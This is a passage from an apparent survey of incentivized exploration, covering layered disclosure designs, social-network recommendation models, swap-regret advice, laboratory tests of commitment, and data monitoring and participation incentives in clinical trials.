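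A planner who does not know how far apart the actions are has to prepare for a small difference. If action 1 were better by only 0.01, the planner would need about a hundred times as many pairs. N exploratory results leave an error of about 1/√N in the averages, so T later agents could together lose up to T/√N, while the explorers could lose up to about N. These losses are equal when N is T^(2/3), and regret grows at that rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. As with Kremer and colleagues' batches, the planner fixes the amount of exploration in advance, and so explores more than necessary when one action is obviously better.

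### A middle layer

The planner cannot add groups after seeing the first results, because the selection would then depend on those results. But the agents' own choices can adapt to the evidence. When there are two actions, Immorlica and colleagues collect the small groups into clusters and add a middle layer of agents called group aggregators. Each aggregator sees all the results from one cluster and nothing else. The agents in the final layer see everything.

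If one action is much better, it looks better in every cluster, and all the aggregators take it. If the actions are close, different actions look better in different clusters by chance, so the aggregators end up trying both. The middle layer therefore explores when the evidence is unclear, even though each aggregator takes the action that looks better in its own cluster. This exploration sacrifices little payoff, because actions that are hard to tell apart differ little in payoff. When the difference is too small to detect reliably from one cluster but large enough to detect from all of them together, the final layer identifies the better action from the pooled data.

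This works only if each action looks better by luck in at least one cluster. With enough results, a given action's average in a given cluster exceeds its true mean by the required margin with probability above 1/4, and the other action's average falls below its true mean by the required margin, also with probability above 1/4. Both happen together with probability above 1/16. The chance that this happens in none of σ clusters is at most (15/16)^σ, so the number of clusters needs to grow only with the logarithm of T.

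The layers' sizes follow from balancing three losses. If each cluster contains T₁ small groups, the bottom layer loses about T₁, ignoring logarithmic factors. The T₂ aggregators attached to a cluster may take the worse action when the difference is too small for the cluster to detect, losing about T₂/√T₁. The final layer can lose about T/√T₂. The three losses are equal when T₁ is T^(4/7) and T₂ is T^(6/7), so regret grows as T^(4/7).

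### Many interlaced layers

With L layers, the exponent of T becomes 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1). As L grows, it approaches 1/2, the best possible rate even for a planner who can give orders. The number of layers needed to reach this rate grows only as log log T.

| Design | Growth of regret | Value for a million agents, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One group with full disclosure | T | 1,000,000 |
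| Two layers | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Three layers | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| Four layers | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| Five layers | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| Order of log log T layers | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Immorlica and colleagues add layers by using the same results several times. If the layers instead formed a tree, in which every group reads σ groups of its own in the layer below, the bottom layer would need σ^(L−1) groups, and all their members would have to choose with very little information.

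Each layer is a square grid of σ² groups. A group in column 3 sees all the results from row 3 of the previous layer, a group in column 4 sees all of row 4, and so on. If the results in row 3 happen to favour action 2, every group in column 3 of the next layer tries action 2. Each row of that layer has one group in column 3, so a later group will find results for action 2 whichever row it sees. Groups also see everything from the layers before that, so their information overlaps, but each layer is so much larger than the earlier ones that the shared old results cannot outweigh the chance variation in the new ones.

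For some differences in quality between the actions, a few groups in a layer continue to try the worse action while others have stopped. The next layer might get too few results to identify the worse action. The planner therefore adds larger groups that see the same results as existing groups. It shows these larger groups' results to every later layer except the next one, so those layers have enough data to drop the worse action.

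With different layer sizes, the same design also learns faster when the problem is easy. If the best action is better than the next best by Δ, regret is at most the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, times a power of log T. The planner does not need to know Δ. The number of past results that each agent t sees is at least t divided by a power of log T.

This success depends on the setting, in which agents learn only from the results they are shown. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) proves that in a different model of social learning, no disclosure policy can make learning efficient, even if the planner also has a finite budget for payments.

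### How many agents the designs need

The table compares growth rates and leaves out very large constants. The three-layer theorem uses 1,024 × ln T clusters. It also uses 1,024 × (ln T)^(2/7) × T^(6/7) aggregators, which is more than the whole population until T reaches about 4 × 10²⁴. The many-layer version that adapts to Δ has σ⁶ small groups in its bottom layer, so it needs more than 10²⁹ agents.

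Immorlica and colleagues chose these constants to make the proofs work, and much smaller ones may be enough. The argument about lucky clusters, for instance, would work with only about 16 × ln T of them. But with the published constants, only the two-layer design could run on a real website. For a million agents, it uses about 24,000 small groups, which would take up about 5 percent of the population if each group were a pair.

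### The numerical study

Immorlica and colleagues also simulated the small groups to measure how much they explore. They counted the times a group tries its less-tried action, and compared this with an algorithm that could choose freely and would try both actions equally often. They measured the exploration lost by relying on agents' own choices as the algorithm's count divided by the group's, so a ratio of 2 means that the group collects half as many results for the neglected action as the algorithm does.

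The simulations cover two actions and, within a plausible class of cases, make conditions as unfavourable as the behavioural model allows. Action 1 is better, and agents are also biased towards it. Immorlica and colleagues varied the group size, the difference between the actions, the strength of the bias, and the number of results, from one to four, that agents need before they rely on an action's average. They ran each setting 100,000 times when studying the effect of group size, and 20,000 times when searching for the best size. The best groups were fairly small, and performance changed little near the best size.

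Some of these cases are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the two actions succeed 55 and 45 percent of the time, which Immorlica and colleagues already consider quite a large difference. If a single result is enough to guide agents, the second member of a pair tries action 2 whenever the first member fails, which is 45 percent of the time. A free algorithm would try it once per pair, or 1/0.45 = 2.2 times as often. In a group of five with no further bias, the ratio is 2.3.

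If agents need four results before they stop favouring action 1, the first four members of a group all take it. The fifth tries action 2 only if at most one of the four succeeded, which happens with probability 24 percent. The price for a group of five is about 10, and adding a sixth member lowers it to 8.6. The bound on regret for the two-layer design grows only with the cube root of the price, so a price of 10 slightly more than doubles it.

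The study did not simulate the middle layers, where the large constants arise, and it involved no human subjects.

### What agents have to be like

The planner does not need to know what agents believe, and agents may differ from one another. One may be hopeful about Chinese restaurants and gloomy about Italian ones, and another may feel optimistic about everything on a sunny day. Once an agent has seen enough results for an action, however, their estimate has to be close to the average. After n results it can differ by at most

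1 / (16√n).

This is a narrow range. After 100 results, the estimate must be within 0.006 of the average, which is about an eighth of the average's standard error. An agent who always rated an action one percentage point too high would violate the condition after about 40 results. Bayesian agents with standard priors eventually satisfy it, because the influence of their initial beliefs shrinks faster than the permitted range. The designs with middle layers rely on this condition because aggregators have to respond to small random differences between clusters. If the aggregators' biases were larger than those differences, they might all take the same action.

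The model also assumes that agents expect a reward of at least 1/3 from an action they have never tried, though any fixed positive number would work. An agent who expected no reward from untried actions would keep choosing a familiar one however often it failed. The model makes no assumption about agents who have seen only a few results, so they may hold strong initial beliefs, but the planner then needs longer groups to overcome them.

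### Leaks between groups

The groups have to be mostly separate, and early leaks do the most harm. If everyone can see what the first two agents did, perhaps because they are celebrities, there is a 20 percent chance in the example that every group starts with a failure for action 1 and a success for action 2. In that case, nobody in any group will take action 1 afterward, however many groups the planner has set up.

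Delayed reviews can cause a similar problem. If reviews take a week to appear, all the agents who arrive in that week may choose action 2 because they prefer it without information. The next agent then sees many results for action 2 at once. If these show that action 2 is better than what agents expect from action 1, the group will probably never try action 1, even if it is better still. Small groups explore because their members see only a few results at a time, and a few bad results for action 2 can occur by chance and lead an agent to try action 1.

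Agents can also see some results from friends and family outside the design. The two-layer design keeps its guarantee if each group sees the results of as many outsiders as it has members, as long as different groups do not see the same outsiders. In the three-layer design, each aggregator can see the results of additional agents from the bottom layer, up to the order of √T₁, and these can be the same agents for every aggregator. A lucky cluster has roughly √T₁ more successes than expected, so outside results cannot cancel this excess if their number is small enough relative to √T₁. Chakarov and colleagues allow agents to have much broader outside information.

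### Choosing what to show after seeing the results

Agents would be suspicious of a planner who looked at the results before deciding which ones to show. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport them, and who earns more if the buyer buys more. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

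Suppose a product has a quality score from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product scores 10 will show the score, since buyers would otherwise assume something lower. Buyers can then infer that a hidden score is at most 9, which gives a salesman with a 9 a reason to show it. The same reasoning continues down the scale until buyers can infer that any hidden score is a 1. Immorlica and colleagues trace this unravelling to Milgrom and to work by Sanford Grossman published in the same year.

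For the same reason, the earlier planner who could prove results but not commit to a policy could not hide a result of 0.8. When the planner chooses in advance which results to show, agents know that some are missing, but they cannot infer anything about those results from the omission.

Real people may not be suspicious enough for unravelling to occur. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. A planner who chose which results to show after seeing them might therefore get some people to explore by misleading them. Results selected before the planner sees them do not mislead agents who take them at face value.

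Silence can also be ambiguous. A working paper by Jonathan Libgober, Beatrice Michaeli and Elyashiv Wiedman, described in UCLA Anderson Review, models company managers and investors who are unsure whether outside news matters for a firm's share price. The managers sometimes disclose bad news and withhold good news, so investors do not always infer the worst from silence.

A planner who selects results in advance must still stick to the selection, but can publish it before the first agent arrives. An agent who is due to see twelve results and gets eleven then knows that one is missing. Agents can check for missing results more easily than they can check whether a coin toss determined a recommendation, although this would not reveal a result that the planner made up.

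## Outside information, differing beliefs and distrust of the planner

So far, the agents have learned about the past only from the planner, apart from the few leaks between groups that Immorlica and colleagues allow. Real diners can see through a restaurant's window how many people are eating there. They may also hold beliefs that the planner does not know, or doubt that the planner follows the announced rule.

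### Agents who see what others chose

Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, add a social network to Kremer and colleagues' model. Agents see which actions their friends chose earlier, but not the rewards those friends received. Even this limited information can make the optimal policy fail. In the example where rewards range from −1 to 5 for action 1 and from −5 to 5 for action 2, agent 3 follows the advice to take action 2 partly because agent 2 may have tried it and found it better. If agent 3 sees that agent 2 took action 1, agent 3 can infer that the first reward was above 1 and that action 2 is still untried, and so refuses the advice.

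Bahar and colleagues' solution gives every explorer the same reason to follow the advice, namely that the first result may have been bad. The planner tells an explorer to take action 2 if the first result was below m₂ or fell in that explorer's own share of the higher results. The planner sizes each share so that action 1's average reward over the bad results and that share is m₂. In the example, the bad results run from −1 to 0. The first explorer's share runs from 0 to 1, the second's from 1 to √2, the third's from √2 to √3, and so on. Covering first results up to 5 takes 25 explorers, compared with five under the optimal policy, because later explorers no longer benefit from what earlier ones found.

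These explorers must not see one another's choices. After a bad first result, all of them would take action 2, so an explorer who sees another take action 1 knows that the result was not bad. A mutual friend's choice can reveal the same information, since it may depend on what the explorers did. The planner therefore picks explorers who are not friends and have no friends in common, and recommends action 1 to everyone else until the experiments are over.

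If nobody has more than F friends, K explorers can finish within 2(K − 1)F² agents. For the 25 explorers in the example, this bound is about 43,000 agents if everyone has at most 30 friends, and 480,000 if everyone has at most 100. At a maximum of about 145 friends, the bound exceeds a population of a million and no longer guarantees that the explorers finish.

A few agents can have many more friends than the rest. The planner divides the bad results into slices and moves to a new slice whenever one of these well-connected agents arrives, so that an explorer who sees them take action 1 learns nothing about the slice now in use. In a population of N, suppose that at most N^β agents have more than N^α friends. The share of agents who take the worse action goes to zero as N grows if

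2α + β < 1.

Bahar and colleagues call this condition tight, but they prove failure for only one network on the boundary, the one in which everybody sees everybody. In that network, an agent who is told "take action 2" and has seen nobody take it knows that they would be the first to try it. Each first explorer must therefore expect action 1's reward to be at most m₂, so the average reward of action 1 over all the first results that lead to any exploration must also be at most m₂. In the example, the largest set of first results that meets this condition is the interval from −1 to 1, which is agent 2's share under the optimal policy, so adding more agents does not increase exploration. The planner still gets exploration in a third of cases, twice as often as under full disclosure.

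### Agents who also see a result

Agents who see others' payoffs as well as their choices are harder to persuade. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) describes an innkeeper who is allergic to shellfish and so has to rely on guests to find out whether a new seafood restaurant is better than the familiar one. The inn has one room, and each guest meets the previous guest and hears where they ate and how it was.

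The new restaurant looks better at first, so guests go there without advice. After a bad meal, the next guest may choose the familiar restaurant, and later guests copy that choice. The innkeeper cannot prevent this by advising only every other guest, because the choice of the guest in between gives the next one information. If guest 2 chose the familiar restaurant, guest 3 can infer that guest 1 either did the same or had a bad meal at the new one.

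The innkeeper first watches the guests. If enough of them go to the new restaurant and most are happy, the innkeeper tosses a biased coin and, on heads, announces that the new restaurant is good. On tails, or if the results were bad or too few, the innkeeper announces a switching phase, sending a guest to the new restaurant if the previous guest went to the familiar one, and to the familiar one if the previous guest had a bad meal at the new one. Guests know that the innkeeper may have seen good results and tossed tails. With the right coin, this possibility makes guests who are asked to switch indifferent between the restaurants.

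The switching phase must eventually end, which slightly upsets this balance, so the innkeeper makes small payments to restore it. Any positive budget is enough if the line of guests is long enough. The result covers the case of two restaurants, one of which has known quality, where each guest learns about only one predecessor.

### Agents who may have seen the whole record

A planner may not know which agents have outside information. Chakarov and colleagues study this case by returning to their example in which action 1 gives a reward between 0 and 1, and action 2 gives 1 with 40 percent probability and 0 otherwise. Each agent now has a 50 percent chance of seeing all past choices and results. The problem is harder than when the planner knows who the informed agents are, because it could then recommend the best action to them and run the usual policy on everyone else.

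If the first agent got 0.6, an agent who knows this will not try action 2, which yields 0.4 on average. Chakarov and colleagues count advice as incentive-compatible only if every agent who might receive it would want to follow it, whatever that agent has seen, so the planner can never recommend action 2 after a first result above 0.4. In 24 percent of cases, the first result is above 0.4 and action 2 would have yielded 1, but nobody finds out. The average loss is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 per agent, however many agents there are.

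The planner can do better by accepting that some agents will ignore the advice. Without outside information, the second agent would explore if the first result was at most about 0.8, and the third would explore if it was higher. The planner now gives the same advice, but if an agent refuses to explore, the planner repeats the advice to the next agent until someone follows it. Since half of the agents are uninformed, this takes two tries on average.

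The uninformed agents must still be willing to follow their recommendations. The third agent has the most reason to hesitate, because an informed second agent may have refused to follow its own. The table shows what an uninformed third agent can expect from following advice to take action 2, over 1,000 separate runs.

| First result | What the second agent did | Runs in which the third agent hears "take action 2" | Total gain from following |
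|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Tried action 2, informed or not | 160 | +128 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Uninformed, tried action 2 | 80 | +32 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Informed, refused | 200 | −40 |
| Above 0.8 | Took action 1, as advised | 200 | −100 |

The total is +20, so the third agent follows. If more than about 64 percent of agents were informed, the total would be negative, and after a first result above 0.8 the planner would have to wait longer before asking anyone to explore.

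The message that brings about exploration here is still "take action 2", although Chakarov and colleagues present this as a case where recommendations fail and more general messages succeed. The planner succeeds because it no longer needs every agent to obey. It could even make the advice suit everyone by saying "take action 2 unless you have seen the record".

If every agent sees the whole record, the planner knows nothing that agents do not, so no message can help. After a first result above 0.4, everybody takes action 1, as under full disclosure. Exploration therefore requires some uninformed agents, though not many. If one agent in a hundred is uninformed, the planner has to repeat each piece of exploratory advice about a hundred times on average.

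### Beliefs that the planner does not know

Private information also makes it hard for agents to interpret what earlier agents did, because they would need to know how likely those agents were to have heard various things elsewhere. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that agents are reasonable, meaning that they avoid an action if some other action is at least as good in every situation they consider possible and better in at least one.

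This leaves agents a lot of freedom when several priors are possible. In one example, either action 1 pays 0.5 and action 2 pays nothing, or the reverse, and nobody knows which. Action 3 pays 0.25 or 0.55 with equal chance. If agents follow any reasonable advice, the planner can have the first agent try action 3 and, if it pays 0.25, have the second try action 1, which reveals the best action. But if agents choose for themselves, they may all stay with action 3, since either alternative could pay nothing and the planner cannot tell them which is better until someone has tried one. In that case, there is a one-half chance that every agent gets 0.25 when 0.5 was available.

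Ramalingam and colleagues give the planner a way to offer credible advice without knowing anyone's prior, and agents' priors may conflict. They use swap regret, a stricter measure of an algorithm's mistakes than ordinary regret. It compares the algorithm's recommendations with every rule for replacing one recommendation by another, such as "whenever the advice is action 3, take action 1 instead". Over L agents, the average swap regret is

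(1/L) × max over φ of Σ [uₜ(φ(Iₜ)) − uₜ(Iₜ)].

Here Iₜ is the action the algorithm recommends to agent t, uₜ(a) is the reward that agent would get from action a, and φ is the replacement rule.

An agent deciding whether to obey asks almost the same question. Suppose you know you are one of 1,000 agents, but not which one. You are told to take action 3 and wonder whether action 1 would be better. If the total swap regret is at most 10 and 500 agents get this advice, switching to action 1 would gain them at most 10/500 = 0.02 each on average. An algorithm can guarantee low swap regret for every sequence of payoffs, so this argument holds whatever you believe about the actions.

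The limit is weaker for rare advice. If only 50 agents hear "take action 3", each could gain 0.2 by ignoring it. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that each agent believes every action has at least probability α of beating all the others by at least Δ. When an action is that much better, an algorithm with low regret must recommend it most of the time. The agent thus expects to hear each recommendation reasonably often, and has reason to think that an unexpected one reflects good results. An agent who was sure that action 3 was bad would not be persuaded.

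### How unsure agents have to be

In Kremer and colleagues' model, agents know which block of the line they are in. Ramalingam and colleagues let the window of possible places differ from agent to agent. They contrast an agent who knows she is customer number 113,495 with one who is unsure of her place by roughly 500 either way. That uncertainty matches the window of about √T mentioned earlier.

That illustration leaves out logarithms and constants, which matter a great deal. If payoffs do not change over time, an agent with a window of L places can gain at most

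ε = sΔ / [α(Δ − s)]

by ignoring the advice, where s is the algorithm's average regret over the window plus 2√(2 ln(2K) / L) to allow for noise. K is the number of actions, and the bound applies only if s is below Δ. Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing algorithm whose total regret over any stretch of the line is of order √(TK ln(TK)). They can also tune it to a given window length, which replaces T with L in this expression.

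The table shows the resulting bounds for a million agents and two actions, with both α and Δ equal to 0.2. The theorem does not specify the constant in the algorithm's regret, so these bounds assume it is 1.

| Places the agent might hold | Most the agent could gain by ignoring the advice | The same, with the algorithm tuned to this window |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 0.64 |
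| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 300,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.47 is weak. In this example, the guarantee is useful only if agents are unsure of their place across a large part of the line. These bounds are upper limits, and the real gain from disobeying may be far smaller. Tuning helps agents with shorter windows, but the average loss over the whole line is then no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

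Payoffs may also drift, but for a window of L places, the change from one agent to the next must be small compared with 1/L. When agents have no idea of their place in a line of T agents, payoffs can change at a rate approaching 1/√T per agent, rather than 1/T, because the line can be divided into shorter windows. If the advice is good enough to follow in each window, it is good enough for an agent who might be in any of them.

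### What an approximate equilibrium concedes

Ramalingam and colleagues' result is an approximate equilibrium, which is weaker than the earlier incentive-compatibility because it is only approximate and because it requires more trust in other agents. Agents who know their exact place only have to trust that everyone before them followed the advice. The first agent has a clear best choice, so the second can predict it, and each later agent can reason the same way. Agents who do not know their place have to assume that everyone else complies. If many do not, the algorithm may lose its low regret, which is the agents' reason to follow it.

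The other concession is that agents could gain up to ε by disobeying, and the theory assumes they comply anyway. This is plausible if ε is small and working out a better choice takes effort. But Chakarov and colleagues show that indifference to small gains can also prevent exploration.

Suppose action 1 yields 0 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5, and action 2 yields 0.48 or 0.51 with equal chance, for an average of 0.495. Agents who respond to any difference in average reward start with action 1. If it yields 0, the planner can report this, and the next agent will try action 2. But agents who ignore differences below 0.04 may all take action 2 out of habit. Nobody then learns whether action 1 yields 1, which lowers the average reward by about 0.25 per agent. Agents' tolerance for small losses helps the planner if it makes them willing to follow advice, but may hurt if it lets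 them stay with a familiar action.

### Agents who doubt that the planner is bound

Doubts about commitment reduce exploration well before agents stop trusting the planner altogether. In the coin example, the planner always recommends action 2 if action 1 paid 0.2, and does so with probability q if it paid 0.8. Suppose agents think there is only a probability ρ that the planner has to keep to this rule, and that otherwise it will always recommend action 2 for the sake of later agents. An agent then believes that the planner recommends action 2 after 0.8 with probability ρq + 1 − ρ. The agent follows only if this is at most 1/2, so the planner has to announce a rule with

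q ≤ (ρ − 1/2) / ρ.

| Agents' belief that the planner is bound | Highest workable q | Chance that the second agent tries action 2 if the planner really is bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 69% |
| 60% | 17% | 58% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Below 50% | none | 0% |

Agents' suspicion therefore makes an honest planner explore less. At 50 percent trust, the planner can do no better than full disclosure, and below that, agents ignore its recommendations. A planner who can prove the results should then publish them instead.

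### Laboratory evidence on commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people respond to this kind of partial commitment. A sender tries to persuade a receiver to take an action that the receiver wants to take in only one of two possible states. The sender announces a rule for sending messages, then learns the state and can secretly revise the rule. The receiver sees the announced rule and a message, which comes from the announced rule with a known probability ρ and otherwise from the revised rule.

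The experiment varied ρ and whether senders could lie or only withhold information. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019, working-paper version) measured informativeness by the correlation between the true state and the action that a Bayesian receiver would take. In the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge, theory predicts that without commitment the correlation is 0 if the prosecutor can lie, because the judge learns nothing, and 1 if he can only withhold evidence, because the judge infers the truth from any silence. With full commitment, the correlation is about 0.53 in both cases. More commitment should therefore make communication more informative when senders can lie and less informative when they can only withhold information.

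Both predictions held. When senders could lie, they revealed much more in the rules they announced than in their secret revisions, and the reverse was true when they could only withhold information. Receivers gave more weight to the announced rule when it was more likely to be binding.

The size of the effects did not always match the theory. With full commitment, communication should have been equally informative whether or not senders could lie, but it was more informative when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blind" senders, who behaved as if they had no commitment even when they did. They found that other explanations, such as a dislike of lying or receivers who do not reason as Bayesians, could not account for the pattern.

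A commitment-blind planner in the coin example would announce that it always recommends action 2, and agents would ignore it. If the same planner could only withhold results, agents would end up seeing all of them. Requiring verifiable evidence thus limits the damage from a planner who misunderstands its own position, though a skilled planner with full commitment does not need this requirement.

The experiment supports exploration policies only indirectly. Its senders wanted to persuade for their own gain, and no later agents stood to benefit from what a receiver tried. Receivers also saw the announced rule and knew the exact chance that it was binding, whereas a driver using a navigation app has to guess both. The results therefore do not show whether people would follow a bare recommendation they knew might be an experiment for other people's benefit.

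Fréchette and colleagues also describe experiments that made the task easier. In one by Nguyen (2017), senders picked from a short list of ready-made rules, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Au and Li (2018) had senders choose the receiver's final beliefs directly, so receivers did not have to apply Bayes's rule, and still found behaviour that standard theory does not explain. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) found that senders kept more for themselves when they persuaded receivers with information than when they paid them. In earlier experiments where senders could lie and could not commit in advance, receivers tended to trust senders too much, as they did in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game.

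## Clinical trials, and the ethics of withholding results

Unlike an app's users, who may never learn that a recommendation was an experiment, patients in a clinical trial know they are part of one. They enrol even though somebody else can see which treatment is doing better. In large trials of serious illnesses, a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians, usually examines the results as they accumulate and advises the trial's sponsor, often a drug company, whether to continue. Like the planner, the committee sees all the results, follows rules fixed in advance and tells participants very little.

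### What the committee sees

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is the FDA's latest guidance on these committees. It is still a draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, so the FDA's 2006 guidance remains in effect.

In the arrangement the draft describes, an independent statistician sorts deaths, side effects and benefits by treatment group and presents them to the committee in a closed session. The sponsor and the doctors running the trial see only combined figures, such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out. The sponsor appoints the committee, but its members should have no other role in the trial and no significant financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee.

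The committee can recommend stopping the trial because the treatment is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show that it works. A written charter and a statistical plan set these criteria beforehand, which gives the committee something like a planner's commitment.

Strict criteria are necessary because the committee looks at the results several times. If a treatment does nothing, one test at the usual 5 percent level wrongly shows an effect one time in twenty. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14 percent. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming limits address this by being very strict at first and looser later. With five tests, stopping at the first requires a difference so large that chance would produce it only about five times in a million. By the last test, the threshold is about four times in a hundred. The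 FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit.

The committee usually recommends continuing, and its report to the sponsor can be a single sentence. The sponsor makes the final decision. While the trial continues, patients can infer that the results have probably not crossed a limit, but they cannot infer which treatment is ahead. "The trial continues" is therefore consistent with many possible results, as "take action 2" is in the recommendation models. The committee can also recommend telling patients about a newly discovered risk and asking them to consent again.

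### What happens when interim results get out

*Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) argues that early figures are often wrong and that releasing them can ruin a trial. One example is a trial comparing two blood-pressure drugs, valsartan and amlodipine, in about 15,000 patients. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan had died, compared with 141 on amlodipine. If the drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 percent of the time. Later deaths were almost evenly divided, at roughly 660 and 680, bringing the totals to 841 and 818 by the end of 2003.

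In a trial of radiation before surgery for rectal cancer, the participating doctors routinely received interim results. These showed no trend in survival, and the trial ended after enrolling only 125 patients. That was too few to establish the doctors' impression that the radiation did not help, but a later trial confirmed it with much better evidence.

In a trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib, early results showed that the drug slowed tumour growth. After these results were released, patients in the comparison group were allowed to switch to the drug, and the trial could no longer show clearly whether the drug affected survival. Switching may have been the best choice for each of those patients.

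Green, Fleming and OʼFallon (1987) compared enrolment and reporting in the trials of two cancer research groups. The group that restricted interim results to monitoring committees had fewer problems with both than the group that had no such committees. In a later review, Fleming and colleagues report that early access to interim results led doctors to lose enthusiasm for enrolling patients, some trials to close because they could not recruit enough, and some researchers to publish positive findings that later results contradicted.

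This supports confidentiality, but two research groups can differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the policy's effect. The evidence also comes partly from the same people, since Thomas Fleming co-wrote both papers and helped devise the O'Brien–Fleming limits. The individual cases in the 2008 paper show that interim results can mislead, but not how often.

Fleming and colleagues' argument also differs from the one in the recommendation models. They want to keep interim figures from people who would read too much into them, so better explanations of statistical uncertainty might make secrecy less necessary. Such explanations would not help in Kremer and colleagues' model, where agents read every figure correctly and the planner withholds results because correct reasoning would lead the agents to stop exploring.

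### Making a trial worth joining

Some trials fail because too few patients join. *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) studies how a trial could use its own early results to make joining attractive. In its example, the old treatment is worth 1 to patients with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, and the new one is worth 2 or −1 with equal probability. Patients can get the old treatment without joining, for an expected value of 0.67. A trial that assigned treatments by a fair coin toss would give them an expected value of only 0.58, so they would not join.

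Li and Slivkins's trial begins with a warm-up stage to find out which treatment looks better. In the main stage, it picks a treatment at random with probability ε and otherwise gives the one that did better in the warm-up. Patients know this rule, but they see neither the warm-up results nor which treatment they receive. They join if

E[value of the assigned treatment] ≥ expected value outside the trial.

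If the trial's designers knew for certain which treatment was better, they could set ε as high as 8/9. Li and Slivkins use half of this, 4/9, to allow for errors in the warm-up. The treatment that looks better then goes to seven patients in nine, and the other to two in nine. If the warm-up has identified the better treatment, patients expect 1.0 from joining.

Because researchers know these odds, they can correct for the imbalance by dividing each patient's result by the probability of getting the treatment that patient received. A patient on the less common treatment then counts as 4.5 patients. The comparison stays fair even if later patients are sicker, because assignment is still random. A planner who only wanted the highest total payoff would soon stop using the worse treatment and have nothing left to compare.

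This makes the trial's estimates less precise. With N patients in the main stage and results scored from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is guaranteed to be at most 4.5/N, compared with 2/N when each patient is equally likely to get either treatment. The trial therefore needs 2.25 times as many patients in the main stage for the same guarantee. Li and Slivkins prove that no design in a broad class can improve on their limit by more than a constant factor.

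The warm-up adds to the cost because its results do not count towards the final estimate. If every patient's result must lie between −1 and 2, their formula requires about 2,800 warm-up patients per treatment in this example. But with results limited to that range, an average of 2 or −1 means that every patient had the same result, so a single patient on the new treatment would show which treatment was better. The required number does not depend on the size of the main stage, so a trial could pay volunteers for the warm-up and then recruit any number of unpaid patients.

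### How trials differ from recommendations

A person who receives a recommendation can reject it, but a patient in Li and Slivkins's model can only accept or decline the whole lottery over treatments. With two treatments, this difference doesn't affect what the planner can achieve. With three or more, the planner's task is easier in the trial, because patients cannot refuse just the treatment they like least.

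Researchers also have to set out a trial's design in advance and reveal it to patients, whereas Waze and TripAdvisor keep their formulas secret. But patients who consent to a trial can still leave it later. Li and Slivkins model only the decision to join, and they doubt that secrecy could persuade people to stay. A patient who can see that a treatment is not working already has much of the trial's information about it.

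Patients may also disagree about which side effects are worth tolerating. Li and Slivkins extend the model to a trial where patients report their preferences, their answers affect their odds of getting each treatment, and they have a reason to answer truthfully. The trial's precision then depends on the patients who are hardest to satisfy. If the trial's designers know how common each type of patient is, they can reduce the influence of rare types that are hard to satisfy.

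Ordinary trials do not try to attract patients in this way. Most keep the odds of getting each treatment fixed, and their monitoring committees protect patients without steering them towards the treatment that is ahead. The FDA does, though, list changing the odds among the adjustments a trial can plan in advance. Mansour and colleagues proposed using hidden exploration in medical trials, but called their idea highly idealized.

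### Is a recommendation deceptive if the rule is public?

In the coin example, an agent who knows the rule and hears "take action 2" correctly believes there is a one-in-three chance that action 1 gave a reward of 0.8. The planner has withheld a fact, as researchers do when they hide which pill is the placebo, but has not caused the agent to believe anything false.

However, people usually take "I recommend this" to mean "I think this is best for you". Publishing a recommendation rule does not change what those words mean to someone who has never read it. Che and Hörner's naive agents, who follow any recommendation, are deceived in this sense, and the planner benefits from their mistake.

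The planner could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence to each recommendation: "One in three recommendations like this asks you to try something for the benefit of later users." Ideal Bayesian agents would behave as before, because they already know this. If the sentence made real people less willing to follow recommendations, some of them must have been following because they misunderstood. A public rule is therefore a good defence only if the people receiving the advice understand it. Clinical trials come closer to this standard because patients agree beforehand that chance will help decide their treatment.

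### Is it enough that each agent gains on average?

In Li and Slivkins's example, joining the trial raises a patient's expected benefit from 0.67 to 1.0, which is an average over two cases. If the new treatment is good, patients in the trial get about 1.70 on average, far more than they would outside. If it is bad, they get about 0.30 and would do better to take the old treatment outside the trial. After the warm-up, the investigators know which case they are in, so half the time they are enrolling patients who they know would be better off elsewhere.

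Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fiduciary Bandits* that users could reasonably see such treatment as a betrayal of trust. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in a client's interest. Under the strictest version of this duty, the planner always chooses what the agent would choose with all the planner's information. This leads to the same choices as full disclosure, and so to very little exploration.

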